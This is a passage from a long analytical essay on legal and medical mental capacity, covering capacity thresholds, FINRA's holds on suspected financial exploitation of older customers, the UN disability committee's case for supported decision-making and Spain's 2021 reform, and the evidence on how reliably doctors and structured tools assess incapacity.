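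The complaint that this threshold weighs autonomy against other harms is correct, but it applies to every rule that acts on uncertain evidence. The English balance of probabilities sets the threshold at 50 percent, which is the best rule only if a false finding of incapacity is as bad as a missed one. If "clear and convincing evidence", the stricter American standard, means about 75 percent, it implies that a false finding is three times as bad. A legislature that adopts either standard makes this comparison, even if it never discusses it. A person who regards the right to decide as absolute can reject the comparison, but she then has to say what a doctor should do when he can't tell whether a patient has that right.

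A power of attorney lets the principal set W herself while she is well, an option a hospital seldom has. Few people would write down a number, but the widow could say that she would rather lose money than have her daughter run her kitchen, and that she wants selling her home to require two signatures but delaying the sale to require only one. She may feel differently later, but her instruction is still better evidence than a doctor's guess of what being overruled would mean to her.

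### What the law accepts

English judges once endorsed the ability version outright. In *Re T* (1992), about a woman who had refused a blood transfusion, Lord Donaldson said, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." The common law likewise requires more understanding to give away a house than to make a small gift.

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 does not require greater capacity for more serious decisions. It tests the same four abilities for every decision and treats serious consequences only as part of the relevant information. The 2007 Code of Practice adds that understanding is even more important when the consequences could be grave, which partly preserves Lord Donaldson's view. In a 2008 family case, the House of Lords held that grave consequences do not raise the standard of proof above the balance of probabilities.

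In *King's College Hospital v C* (2015), a woman who had damaged her kidneys in a suicide attempt refused dialysis, although her doctors thought she had a good chance of recovery. The judge held that the hospital had not proved she lacked capacity, and she died soon afterward. The hospital's case would have been easier to prove under either version of the sliding scale. English law has therefore formally rejected both, though a careful assessor still spends longer on a refusal of dialysis than on a flu shot.

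The sliding scale has more support in American practice. Paul Appelbaum, who helped develop the four-abilities model, advised doctors in 2007 to make the test stricter as the likely consequences become more serious. Courts dealing with property tend to consider the complexity of the transaction instead. In *Andersen v. Hunt* (2011), a California appeals court read the state's capacity statute as requiring more mental function for more complicated transactions, and judged a simple change to a trust by the easier test for wills.

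American law often adjusts the standard of proof in the opposite direction from the sliding scale. The Supreme Court held in *Addington v. Texas* (1979) that a state needs clear and convincing evidence to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital, because so much of that person's liberty is at stake. In the formula's terms, the Court raised the threshold because W was large, whereas Buchanan and Brock would lower it where M is large. Both adjustments are legitimate, and a rule that makes only one of them accounts for only half of the ratio.

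Some health-care statutes require more proof for particular decisions. New York, for example, requires a second opinion before anyone withdraws life-sustaining treatment. The 2023 Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act contains an asymmetry of the kind Wicclair criticized, because it protects a patient's request for life-sustaining treatment more than her refusal of it. A second finding of incapacity can't defeat the request. The drafters have a fair defense, since a patient wrongly kept alive can still refuse treatment later, while death is irreversible.

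### A pause on the money

American securities regulation comes close to the third row of the table. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a not-for-profit body that writes rules for brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It lets a firm stop a suspicious payment for a few weeks without proving that anyone lacks capacity.

The current text of FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* covers all customers aged 65 or over, with or without signs of impairment, and younger adults whom the firm reasonably believes to have an impairment that leaves them unable to protect their own interests. If the firm "reasonably believes" that someone has financially exploited the customer, is doing so, or has tried or will try to, it may, but need not, hold a payment out of the customer's account or a trade in it. The rule protects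 firms that follow it from discipline under certain other FINRA rules.

Each extension needs something more from the firm:

| Stage | Business days | What the firm needs |
|---|---|---|
| First hold | 15 | A reasonable belief, an immediate internal review, and notice within two business days |
| First extension | 10 | A review that supports the belief |
| Second extension | 30 | The same, plus a report to a state regulator, agency or court |

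The maximum is therefore 55 business days, or eleven weeks, unless a state authority or a court shortens or lengthens it. Until FINRA (2022) amended the rule, the limit was 25 days and firms could hold payments but not trades. Only someone in a supervisory, compliance or legal role may authorize a hold, and the firm must keep a record of its reasons.

The hold is a much smaller step than a springing power. The money stays in the customer's account, and nobody gains authority to spend it or make a different choice for her. The hold can also stop an agent, because the rule's definition of exploitation includes using a power of attorney to take control of someone's money by deception. If the widow's daughter were emptying the account, the firm could hold the payment even if she had a valid certificate.

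The firm sends the notice to everyone authorized on the account and to the customer's trusted contact, except anyone it suspects. A trusted contact is someone the firm may call with concerns but who has no power over the account. Long and Mierswa explain in a comment letter to FINRA that Rule 4512 has required firms since 2018 to ask all non-institutional customers whether they want to name one. Customers may decline. InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 42 percent of investors had named a contact, up from 38 percent in 2021. Nearly half of the rest said they would if asked, which suggests that firms are asking poorly. NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, cites FINRA's finding that some firms had not told customers in writing when the firm might call the contact.

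FINRA proposed longer holds and related changes in January in *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), and filed a version with the SEC on August 13 (FINRA, 2026). The maximum hold under Rule 2165 would rise from 55 to 145 business days, in three further steps of 30. Firms could call the trusted contact an "emergency contact", and a customer could name one person for all her accounts at a firm. A new Rule 2166 would allow a delay of up to ten business days for customers of any age if the firm reasonably believes fraud is involved. FINRA's *Notices* listed no adoption of these changes as of December 1, 2026.

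Congress is close to giving mutual funds a similar power. Almazora (2026), in *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions*, reports that the Senate passed the Financial Exploitation Prevention Act on November 18 and that industry groups were urging the president to sign it. Funds that opt in could delay a withdrawal for 15 business days, and for 10 more if they confirm the exploitation.

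A low threshold suits the first three weeks because stolen savings are usually never recovered, and most customers can wait that long for a payment. But W depends on what the money is for. A capable widow who needs it to complete a house purchase may lose the house, and if the firm blocks her from selling a falling stock, lifting the hold later won't restore the price.

The proposed 145 business days, about 29 weeks, are harder to justify. Up to day 55, each extension requires a further step from the firm, first its own review and then a report to an outside authority. According to InvestmentNews, the firm could extend the hold for the last 90 days only if it kept following up with the authority, received no response, and still believed that the exploitation was continuing. An agency's silence is not evidence of theft, so W would keep rising while p stayed the same. The proposal's supporters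 are responding to a real problem, since the National Adult Protective Services Association told FINRA that investigations of this kind "can take longer than a year". The head of the American Securities Association, an industry group, objected to "months-long freezes" for customers who have done nothing wrong. A better rule would let the firm ask a court for the extra months, so that someone has to review the evidence again before the customer has waited half a year for her money.

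## Support in place of any capacity threshold

Every rule so far lets someone else decide for the widow once there is strong enough evidence that she lacks capacity. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014) rejects that idea. The Committee is a group of independent experts who monitor how countries carry out the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. It holds that no finding about the widow's mind, however accurate, justifies taking a decision away from her, and that she is entitled to help in making it.

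### What Article 12 requires

Most countries have ratified the Convention, but the United States has signed it without ratifying it. Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others", and states must give them access to the support they need to use it. Legal capacity covers holding rights, such as owning a house, and exercising them, such as selling it. Mental capacity is a person's skill at making decisions. Most countries let people exercise their rights only if they have enough mental capacity, and the Committee wants to end that requirement.

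The Committee therefore rejects tests based on diagnosis, the outcome of a choice, or function. It objects to the functional test because states apply it in a discriminatory way to disabled people, and because anyone who fails it loses a basic right on the presumption that an assessor can see how their mind works. States may still limit legal capacity on grounds that apply to everybody, such as bankruptcy.

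If nobody can work out what a person wants, even after significant efforts, the Committee replaces the "best interests" standard with the "best interpretation of will and preferences". Suppose the widow has a stroke and can't communicate. Her daughter would try to make the choice her mother would have made, judging by what her mother has said and how she has lived, even if another choice would be better for her.

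The Committee's comments carry authority but don't bind states, and the Convention is less clear than the Committee's reading suggests. Article 12 also requires measures relating to legal capacity to be proportionate, as short as possible, and regularly reviewed. Those conditions make most sense if some measures restrict what a person can do, although they could also apply to intensive support. When Canada and Australia ratified the Convention, both declared that they understood it to permit substitute decisions with safeguards.

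### Why no finding should be enough

A healthy man of forty can sell his house cheaply to impress a new girlfriend, and nobody will ask whether he weighed the price. A widow with dementia who sells hers cheaply may have to show that she did. English law creates this inequality by requiring an impairment of the mind or brain before it finds that someone lacks capacity. Legislators could drop that requirement and test everyone's reasoning, but hardly anybody wants the man of forty to be tested. Supporters of the current test therefore have to explain why people who reason poorly lose the right to make a decision only if they also have a disorder.

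The second argument is that a person's ability to decide depends on the help she gets. An assessor may explain three times that the widow must move out if she sells, and find that she can't use the information. She might be able to use it after spending an afternoon in the flat she would move to. A finding of incapacity always depends on the help the person has had so far, but the certificate doesn't record that help.

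A threshold also weakens the reasons to keep helping. Once the daughter may decide, nobody has to arrange the afternoon in the flat. *Can safeguards make psychiatric coercion harder to end?* (Widlas-Klimsiak, 2026) makes this argument about psychiatry, where forced treatment may look medically necessary only because nobody has paid for voluntary crisis support. The paper adds that careful rules can entrench the practice they regulate, because officials start to ask only whether they have met the legal conditions. A well-designed certificate of incapacity could likewise lead a family to ask only whether its conditions have been met.

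These arguments are strong against a capacity threshold that assessors apply early and casually, but weaker against one they apply only after real support has failed, because someone still has to decide what happens to the principal's house.

### Help that leaves the decision with her

In supported decision-making, the widow might choose her sister as her supporter. They sign an agreement that lists the decisions the sister will help with and lets the sister see the relevant papers. When an offer for the house arrives, the sister collects the documents, goes through them with the widow, asks the questions the widow forgets to ask, and helps her tell the buyer what she has decided. The widow signs the contract herself, since her sister has no power to sign it for her.

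Texas passed the first American statute recognizing supported decision-making agreements in 2015, and many states have followed. British Columbia goes further by letting a person make a "representation agreement" even if she couldn't make an ordinary contract. The factors in deciding whether she can make one include whether she wants a representative, whether she can show approval or disapproval of other people, and whether she and the representative have a relationship of trust. But the representative may have authority to decide for her as well as to help her decide, so the scheme doesn't end substitute decision-making, though it makes appointing an agent easier.

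The Committee wants support to cost little or nothing, and the person must be free to end it at any time. Banks and other third parties need a way to check a supporter's identity and to challenge a supporter who ignores the person's wishes. Nobody should have to take a mental capacity test to get support.

Some statutes instead build support into the definition of capacity. The Uniform Law Commission's 2023 Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act defines supported decision-making as help from people the individual chooses in making or communicating a decision, including help in understanding it. A patient who meets the Act's test only with that help still has capacity. If she understands the surgeon's explanation only when her sister repeats it in familiar words, the decision is still hers. The result would be much the same in England, where there is a duty to help a person decide before finding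 that she lacks capacity.

More people meet the capacity threshold under this definition, but the threshold remains. The Committee considers this insufficient because it thinks states must abolish substitute decision-making, not just offer support alongside it. In 2023 it told Germany that a major guardianship reform had not eliminated all substitute decisions, according to extracts collected by the International Disability Alliance. It criticized Finland on similar grounds in 2025.

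### Spain abolishes incapacitation

Spain's Law 8/2021, which took effect on September 3, 2021, went further than most reforms. It abolished incapacitation and adult guardianship and gave every adult the same legal capacity. Ribot Igualada (2023) explains in *The reforms of Spanish law on legal capacity and supported decision-making* that courts were previously supposed to tailor restrictions to each person but usually removed the person's legal autonomy entirely. Judgments commonly barred people from marrying, voting or making a will.

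Arrangements a person makes herself, such as a power of attorney signed before a notary, now take priority. If there are none, an informal carer can help, and a court orders formal support only if that help isn't enough. A daughter who already cares for her mother can handle small matters without a judge's permission, but she needs it to sell her mother's house.

A carer may act alone in transactions of "little economic relevance", but the boundary between these and larger matters has caused trouble. Luque Jiménez (2026) asks whether a bank manager will let a carer withdraw money from an account in her mother's name. In 2023, prosecutors and banking associations agreed on guidance that covers ordinary income and expenses and suggests official spending statistics as a reference for cash withdrawals with no stated purpose. (Average spending per person was €14,807 in 2024, the latest year available.)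 The guidance doesn't bind the banks, and Luque Jiménez finds that its effects have been uneven or barely noticeable.

A more serious problem is that court-ordered support can bring back the old restrictions. Ribot Igualada writes that once a court has ordered support, judges and lawyers may go on assuming that the person can't act alone in the matters it covers. On the prevailing view of the new Civil Code, she or her heirs can have a contract annulled because she made it without her supporter, even if she was capable of agreeing to it. Other scholars would uphold the contract if she didn't need the support. If the prevailing view is right, a capable person under court-ordered support is worse off than she would be under a functional test, where a court would at least ask whether she understood the contract.

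Five days after the law took effect, Spain's Supreme Court decided the case of a man who hoarded rubbish in his home and refused help. The court imposed support against his will because it found that his disorder kept him from seeing that he needed it, and that reasoning is very close to a finding of incapacity.

Notin's *Un cambio trascendental en décadas* reports that since the reform more people arrange support privately through notaries, but that some judgments keep unnecessary controls. Judges and prosecutors had to review thousands of old orders, and many felt overwhelmed. This evidence shows how courts and notaries have responded, but doesn't establish whether disabled Spaniards now make more of their own decisions or lose more money.

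Peru abolished guardianship for disabled adults in 2018, but its Civil Code still restricts the legal capacity of a person in a coma who had not already chosen a supporter.

### Coma, delirium and mania

A patient in a coma can't decide anything, however good her support is. Under the Committee's rule, somebody first concludes that her will is impossible to determine and then acts on the best interpretation of it. Critics say this conclusion amounts to a finding of incapacity.

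Defenders reply that the finding concerns what other people know, so it is up to those people to keep trying. Michael Bach and Lana Kerzner, who proposed a detailed model for Ontario in 2010, would let a "facilitator" decide only when nobody who knows the person can interpret what she wants, and she would keep her legal capacity throughout. The critics are right that this is a threshold, but far fewer people fall below it than below a capacity threshold. The widow would stay above it because everyone knows what she wants.

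Delirium is harder for the Committee. Suppose the widow breaks her hip, becomes delirious after surgery, and tries to pull out her drip because she thinks the nurses are poisoning her. Her will is easy to determine, so the rule about best interpretation doesn't apply, and the Committee insists on respect for a person's decisions "at all times, including in crisis situations". Taken literally, that requires the nurses to let her pull it out. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that the Committee's position would damage other rights of the people it meant to protect, including their rights to health and life.

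George Szmukler, a psychiatrist sympathetic to the Convention, proposes to solve this problem by separating will from preferences. A person's will consists of her settled commitments, and her preferences are what she wants at the moment. The delirious widow prefers to remove the drip, but her will is to walk again, which is why she had the surgery. The distinction also works for mania. If a man gives away his savings in a fortnight after being careful with money all his life, those decades of care are evidence of his will.

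But somebody still has to decide that his present wishes don't count, and a man who has sincerely changed his mind about money could look much the same. Other defenders would rely on the doctrine of necessity, which lets doctors treat anybody in an emergency, disabled or not. That works for an unconscious patient, but when a patient refuses treatment, necessity helps only if the doctors have some reason to disregard her refusal, and the obvious reason is that she can't make the decision.

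Ruck Keene and colleagues therefore doubt that a capacity test must deny anyone's rights. On their account, a properly applied test identifies situations in which a person can't make her own decision, and whether the law treats her equally depends on what happens next. This is the better view of delirium, but it doesn't excuse the many findings of incapacity that assessors make about people who could have decided with more help.

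A supporter who manipulates the person raises a different problem. If the sister wants the house sold cheaply to her son, she can choose which papers to read aloud, and the widow will sign. An agent under a power of attorney at least signs in her own name, so there is a record of who made the decision. The Committee's answer is to look for signs of fear, aggression, threats, deception or manipulation in the relationship, while respecting the person's right to take risks. This avoids testing the widow's capacity and would protect people whom no capacity test covers. But it depends on an outsider noticing the signs, and support usually takes place in private, at home.

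### What the studies have measured

In 2013 Nina Kohn, Jeremy Blumenthal and Amy Campbell looked for evidence that supported decision-making gives people more control over their lives, and found very little. They worried that it might give control to unsupervised supporters. Kohn was later the reporter for the 2023 uniform act, so her doubts evidently didn't lead her to reject support.

Most studies since then have been small. Elizabeth Pell and Virginia Mulkern evaluated a two-year Massachusetts pilot in which nine adults with intellectual or developmental disabilities made their own decisions with supporters they had chosen. The evaluators found no abuse, but there was no comparison group, and every participant had somebody they trusted. Christine Bigby and colleagues reviewed small Australian pilots from 2010 to 2015 and found that organizers had difficulty recruiting supporters. Supporters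 are hardest to find for people with no family or friends, who most need a safeguard against a bad agent.

Randomized trials have tested a narrower kind of help, in which someone works with a psychiatric patient to record her wishes for a future crisis. In a French trial by Aurélie Tinland and colleagues (2022), 394 people with serious mental illness received usual care or help from a peer worker in writing a directive. Over the next year, 27 percent of those offered help had a compulsory admission, compared with about 40 percent of those given usual care. An English trial of 569 people by Graham Thornicroft and colleagues (2013) tested crisis plans agreed with the clinical team and found no significant difference in compulsory admissions. Doctors in both countries could still override a refusal, so the French result is evidence that support can reduce coercion while a threshold remains.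 No trial appears to have tested support without a threshold.

### The Council of Europe keeps the test

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)8* (2026), adopted on June 17, takes a middle position on mental healthcare. Care should require the patient's free and informed consent. If the law treats her as lacking the capacity to consent, staff should respect her will and preferences. A finding of incapacity therefore still matters, but it doesn't let staff do whatever they think best. Exceptions need strict legal safeguards, but the text doesn't define when they may arise.

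39 Essex Chambers think the recommendation may be a turning point in the Convention's influence. Widlas-Klimsiak is more cautious. The recommendation is not binding, and a government can adopt the language of autonomy while leaving the same people in charge. She would judge it by whether professionals have to document their efforts to obtain consent, and whether an independent body can order them to stop treatment.

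The Council of Europe has also been preparing a binding treaty on involuntary treatment. Heuwing (2026) reports in *A Vote Against Making Things Worse* that the Council's Parliamentary Assembly unanimously rejected the draft in January. Thirteen organizations want governments to abandon the treaty and carry out the recommendation instead, according to the European Disability Forum's *Council of Europe must not legitimise coercion in psychiatry*.

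### When the principal chose the test herself

A principal who signs a springing power asks for the capacity test that the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities condemns. Whether the Committee would count her document as substitute decision-making depends partly on how it defines the term. In 2014 it listed three features of such regimes: they remove a person's legal capacity, even for one decision; someone else can appoint the substitute against her will; and the substitute follows her objective best interests. The list joined these features with "and", so a power of attorney seemed to fall outside the definition, because the principal chooses her own agent. The Committee's *General comment No. 1, Corrigendum* (2018) replaced "and" with "or", so any one of the features is now enough.

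An arrangement now needs only one of the defining features to count as substitute decision-making. An English lasting power of attorney seems to qualify, since the agent must act in the principal's best interests. An American power of attorney over property may still fall outside the definition, because the principal keeps her own legal powers and the agent must follow her known expectations where possible.

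The Committee wants the person to decide when her advance directive takes effect and to write this into the document. It also says the starting point should not depend on an assessment that she lacks mental capacity. The widow chose her own starting point, but her wording, "when my doctor certifies that I can't manage", makes it depend on such an assessment.

It makes more sense to forbid the state to impose a capacity test on people who plan ahead, while letting them choose one, than to rule out every capacity test. Under a strict rule against such tests, the law should refuse to enforce the widow's clause. That would be an odd way to respect her will, since she understood the clause and preferred it to giving her daughter immediate authority. If the doctor certifies her incapacity and she doesn't object, honoring the trigger carries out her wishes.

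If the principal objects, her objection conflicts with the wish she expressed by signing the power. The Committee's principles favor the later wish, since she may refuse or end support at any time. Her springing power would then work only while she accepted its use. That would be enough for many families, such as one where a mother has left a gas bill unpaid and is relieved when somebody pays it. It would not be enough for a principal who signed because she expected to resist help when she needed it.

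A principal can avoid some of this conflict by choosing a trigger that doesn't require anyone to judge her mind. The widow could authorize her daughter to pay the household bills whenever one is sixty days overdue. Anyone can check whether a bill is overdue, and if the widow was only on holiday, the mistake does her very little harm. This kind of clause satisfies the Committee, and for routine payments it is probably better than a certificate, whatever one thinks of Article 12.

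The sale of the house has no such outward sign. The widow opens her mail, returns the buyer's calls and signs in the right places, but she still plans to spend Christmas in the house. Her sister can keep explaining that she will have to leave. If the explanations never work, her daughter can stop the sale only if someone is allowed to find that the widow is unable to use what she has been told.

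## How reliably incapacity can be established

A finding that the widow can't use what her sister tells her about the house shouldn't depend on which doctor she sees, but for people with mild Alzheimer's disease, such findings often do. Marson et al. (1997), in *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimers-Disease*, showed five physicians the same videotaped interviews with 29 such patients and 16 healthy older people. The physicians came from geriatric psychiatry, geriatric medicine and neurology, had all assessed people with dementia before, and didn't know who had a diagnosis. Each judged whether each person was competent to consent to treatment. They agreed 98 percent of the time about the healthy people but only 56 percent of the time about the patients.

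Two assessors who decided by tossing coins would agree about half the time, so researchers report kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement. Kappa is 0 when assessors agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. For the patients, kappa was 0.14, too low for the study to rule out chance, and seven of the ten pairs of physicians disagreed significantly.

All five physicians watched the same tapes, so patients' good and bad days can't explain the disagreement, though they would add to it outside a study. The study compared the physicians only with one another, so it can't show which of them were right.

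### A narrower question

Marson et al. (2000) asked physicians a more exact question in a follow-up study, *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency*. They filmed 21 people with mild or moderate Alzheimer's disease and 10 healthy older people working through two hypothetical medical decisions, one about a tumor and one about heart disease. Five physicians judged each person under five legal standards, such as understanding the options or giving rational reasons, and then gave an overall verdict. For the people with Alzheimer's disease, the physicians' overall verdicts agreed 76 percent of the time (kappa 0.48).

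Marson et al. conclude that knowing the specific legal standards can make doctors' judgments of capacity more consistent. That is probably right, but the evidence comes from comparing two studies with different patients. Eleven of the 21 patients in the second study had moderate disease, and their incapacity may have been easier to see.

The physicians' agreement also varied with the standard. They agreed most often, 84 percent of the time, on whether the patient could express a choice, but this was not clearly better than chance, presumably because nearly every patient could. Agreement beyond chance was highest on understanding (kappa 0.57) and lower on reasons (0.39). The physicians agreed only 67 percent of the time on whether patients appreciated the consequences of their choice. The widow's trouble with her house is a problem of appreciation, since she can state the moving date but doesn't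 apply it to herself.

Doctors can disagree about capacity even when they assess the same written case. *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* reports how 223 physicians in Japan, Britain and the United States judged one such case. Thirty-one thought that the patient had full capacity, 123 that her capacity was diminished, and 69 that she had none. The proportions did not differ significantly between countries. A yes-or-no certificate would have forced the 123 who judged her capacity diminished to choose between capacity and incapacity.

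### The patients doctors miss

On hospital wards, the usual mistake is to overlook incapacity. In 2004 Raymont and colleagues reported on 302 consecutive patients admitted to acute medical wards in London. They counted 72 as incapable without an interview, because these patients were unconscious, severely impaired or unable to express a choice. Another 71 refused to take part or spoke no English. The researchers interviewed the remaining 159 with a structured tool and judged that 31 percent of them, about 50 people, lacked capacity. The clinical teams had recognized 12 of the 50. *Overestimating patients' capacity* cites this study to support its claim that doctors routinely mistake incapable patients for capable ones.

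The reference standard here, the answer counted as correct, was the researchers' own interview. They had more time than the ward doctors and were looking for incapacity, so their judgments were probably better, but they could still be wrong. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* used a psychiatrist's examination as its standard. Of 52 patients who lacked capacity within three days of admission to a general medical ward, 38 were obvious cases and the psychiatrist identified the other 14.

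*Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?* (Sessums et al., 2011) reviewed 43 prospective studies of treatment decisions by adults without severe mental illness and found that clinicians recognized 42 percent of the patients who lacked capacity. *Resident Proficiency in Assessing Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, a 2026 project to train junior doctors, still cites that figure, along with a finding by Ganzini and colleagues that physicians commonly equate cognitive impairment with incapacity and think of capacity as all-or-nothing. Doctors can therefore both miss incapacity and overstate it. A doctor who overlooks a widow's dementia will miss her incapacity to sell her house, but noticing it may lead the doctor to certify that she can't run her weekly budget either.

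### The same finding at home and in the hospital

Clinicians in the review were 7.9 times as likely to find incapacity in a person who lacked capacity as in one who had it (a likelihood ratio of 7.9), so a finding of incapacity was substantial evidence. The probability that such a finding is correct also depends on how common incapacity is among the people assessed. Sessums and colleagues estimated that 2.8 percent of healthy older people and 26 percent of medical inpatients lacked capacity.

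By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person lacks capacity after a finding of incapacity equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For a healthy older person, the odds beforehand are 0.028 / 0.972, or about 0.029. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 7.9 gives odds of 0.23, which is a probability of 0.23 / 1.23, or 19 percent. For an inpatient, the same calculation gives 74 percent.

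If clinicians detect 42 percent of incapable people and the positive likelihood ratio is 7.9, they wrongly find incapacity in about 5.3 percent of capable people (42 / 7.9).

| Out of 1,000 people | Healthy older people | Medical inpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Lack capacity | 28 | 260 |
| Lack capacity, and the doctor says so | 12 | 109 |
| Have capacity, but the doctor finds that they lack it | 52 | 39 |
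| Findings of incapacity that are correct | 19% | 74% |

The doctor is equally skilled in both columns, but the first contains so few incapable people that a small error rate among capable people produces most of the findings of incapacity. The likelihood ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 13, so the probability that a person found incapable is incapable ranges from 7 to 27 percent for the healthy person and from 49 to 82 percent for the inpatient. On the invented costs used earlier, even a 27 percent probability would not justify taking over the healthy person's house sale, though it could justify a two-week delay.

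Unlike a healthy volunteer, the widow has early dementia and is planning Christmas in a house she is about to sell. If those facts alone make the probability that she lacks capacity for the sale 50 percent, a finding of incapacity raises it to 89 percent. That is probably too high, because the judgments of the physicians who watched Marson's tapes suggest that most of the patients behind the likelihood ratio of 7.9 were easier to assess than she is. The result also depends heavily on the initial 50 percent, and a certificate seldom explains the basis for such an estimate. A doctor should record why somebody asked for the assessment as well as the finding.

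Hospital records are an unreliable source for these starting odds because staff choose whom to assess. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* examined the records of more than 17,000 patients at a South London mental health trust and found that the share of patients found to lack capacity fell as the Mental Capacity Act came into use. The study suggests that staff at first assessed mainly the obvious cases and later assessed patients more routinely.

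### What a structured interview adds

The best-known structured tool is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), which follows the American model of four abilities. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* describes it as a way for clinicians to gather and organize information about a patient's abilities. The clinician still has to decide whether those abilities are good enough.

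Assessors who use the MacArthur tool can be very consistent. Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues (2013) tested it on 39 psychiatric inpatients in *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, and agreement on individual items ranged from 0.93 to 1, where 1 is perfect. Agreement on scores is easier to reach than agreement on capacity, but that can be high too. In another study, two interviewers separately saw 55 psychiatric patients, one to seven days apart, and their yes-or-no judgments of capacity reached a kappa of 0.82. These patients may have differed from one another more than people with mild Alzheimer's disease do, which would make it easier to agree on who had capacity.

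In early dementia, the tool may not detect every difficulty. *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, published in October 2026, compared 30 patients with 30 healthy people. The patients scored lower on understanding but not significantly lower on appreciation, reasoning or making a choice. An earlier study, using a different instrument, found appreciation and reasoning impaired in mild Alzheimer's disease. Groups of 30 are small enough that a real difference could easily go undetected, but the two instruments may also give different results, in which case the widow could pass one test and fail the other.

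Sessums and colleagues thought that only three of the nine instruments that researchers had compared with a reference standard were both easy to use and accurate enough to help. They preferred the Aid to Capacity Evaluation (ACE), which is free and comes with a training module. The table applies the review's likelihood ratios to a medical inpatient who has a 26 percent chance of lacking capacity before assessment. The review gives no ratio for a negative judgment by an unaided clinician, so the table's figure for that case is derived from the other two.

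| Method | Chance of incapacity after a positive result | Chance of incapacity after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's own judgment | 74% | 18% |
| Aid to Capacity Evaluation | 75% | 7% |
| Understanding Treatment Disclosure | 68% | 5% |
| Hopkins Competency Assessment Test | 95% | 0% |

The Hopkins test's excellent figures are very uncertain, with a range of 3.5 to 846 around its positive likelihood ratio. The ACE has much firmer support because researchers validated it in the largest of the studies. A positive ACE result is only slightly stronger evidence of incapacity than a clinician's own opinion, but the ACE misses fewer people. Among 1,000 inpatients, it would identify about 210 of the 260 who lack capacity, compared with 109 for unaided clinicians. It would also wrongly flag about 70 capable patients instead of 39. That trade-off is good for a family worried about unpaid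 bills but may not be for a principal who fears losing control.

Doctors often instead use the Mini-Mental State Examination, a general test of memory and thinking scored out of 30. A score below 20 makes incapacity more likely, and a score above 24 makes it much less likely. Scores from 20 to 24 barely change the likelihood, and many people with early dementia score in that range.

### Correct by whose judgment

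There is no independent standard for checking an assessment of capacity. *Capacity to Consent to Clinical Research*, a review of instruments for research volunteers, notes that developers generally validated their tools against physicians' judgments and rarely asked whether patients, relatives or legal authorities would agree. If an instrument and a physician disagree about someone, the comparison can't show which is wrong, and Marson's first study gives little reason to favor the physician's judgment.

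Greater agreement among physicians doesn't show that their judgments of capacity are correct, because they could all be applying a standard that is too strict. *In the Literature* (2008) asks whether physicians who become more consistent by using the same set of questions also agree about how much understanding is enough.

The choice of standard can change the result for a large share of patients. In *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent*, 84 percent of 37 patients failed on at least one ability when researchers based the pass mark on the scores of healthy people. When they based it on expert judgment, 62 percent failed on the same answers.

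The measured rate of incapacity can depend heavily on a single point on a scale. *Medical Decision-Making Incapacity among Newly Diagnosed Older Patients with Hematological Malignancy* rated 114 patients with blood cancer from 0 to 4 and treated any score below 4 as some degree of incompetence. Twenty-eight patients (24.6 percent) scored below 4, but half of them scored 3. Counting a 3 as competent would have reduced the rate to 12.3 percent.

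New instruments for assessing capacity keep appearing, but reliability remains a problem. A 2025 review, *Assessment of decisional capacity*, found 23 instruments for treatment decisions, six of them published since 2018. Most are based on the same four abilities but measure them in different ways.

### People who talk well and manage badly

Nearly all these tools rely on what a person says in an interview. Some people with damage to the frontal lobes, which help to plan and control behavior, can explain exactly what they ought to do but then fail to do it. Neuropsychologists call this the frontal lobe paradox. The interview helps to hide the problem because the assessor raises each issue, keeps the conversation on track and removes distractions, which nobody does for the person at home.

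Suppose a widow tells a doctor that she never gives bank details to strangers and explains why, but her bank statement shows three payments last month to men who phoned about her roof. A doctor who assesses only her answers will find that she has capacity to manage her account. The payments don't prove him wrong, since many capable people smoke even though they know they shouldn't. He should show her the bank statement and ask what happened. If she says that she felt sorry for the last caller and decided to take the risk, she has weighed the danger. If she can't see how her rule applied to those calls, or gives the same good answer and then pays another caller, she probably can't use what she knows when she needs it.

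Whatever the decision, an assessor can listen politely and still fail to ask questions that could reveal incapacity. In *London Borough of Camden v BW*, discussed in 39 Essex Chambers' July 2026 report, a psychiatrist instructed as an expert concluded that BW, a young autistic woman, could decide whether to take psychotropic medication and whether to share information with her sister. He hadn't asked her about the likely result of stopping the medication, which was that she would become aggressive and lose her placement. He also hadn't explored her often-stated view that she didn't need her current care arrangements. The first judge thought the assessment superficial in key respects and found that BW lacked capacity for both decisions.

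Researchers have some tools for comparing answers with conduct. *Practical judgment in aging*, published in March 2026, used the Test of Practical Judgment, in which a person says what she would do about 15 everyday problems, three of them involving money. Trained raters score the answers very consistently, and somebody who knows the person fills out a companion questionnaire about her judgment in similar situations. An assessor could look more closely at areas where the two differ. But three questions about money can't establish whether the widow can sell a house, and the person who knows her best may be the daughter who would gain authority over the house.

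English assessors now have specific guidance on financial capacity. 39 Essex Chambers report that the Association of Lifetime Lawyers published *Professional Guidance on Financial Capacity* on June 22, 2026, to help practitioners assess it in a structured and defensible way. Structure should make assessors more consistent and their mistakes easier to find, but a defensible assessment can still be wrong, particularly if nobody has checked the principal's bank statements.

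### Looking only when a patient disagrees

An audit published in 2013 examined 95 sets of case notes from the general medical wards of an English teaching hospital. It found that 52 patients had conditions such as delirium or dementia that often impair capacity. Staff had assessed capacity in seven patients, all of whom disagreed with the medical team about their treatment.

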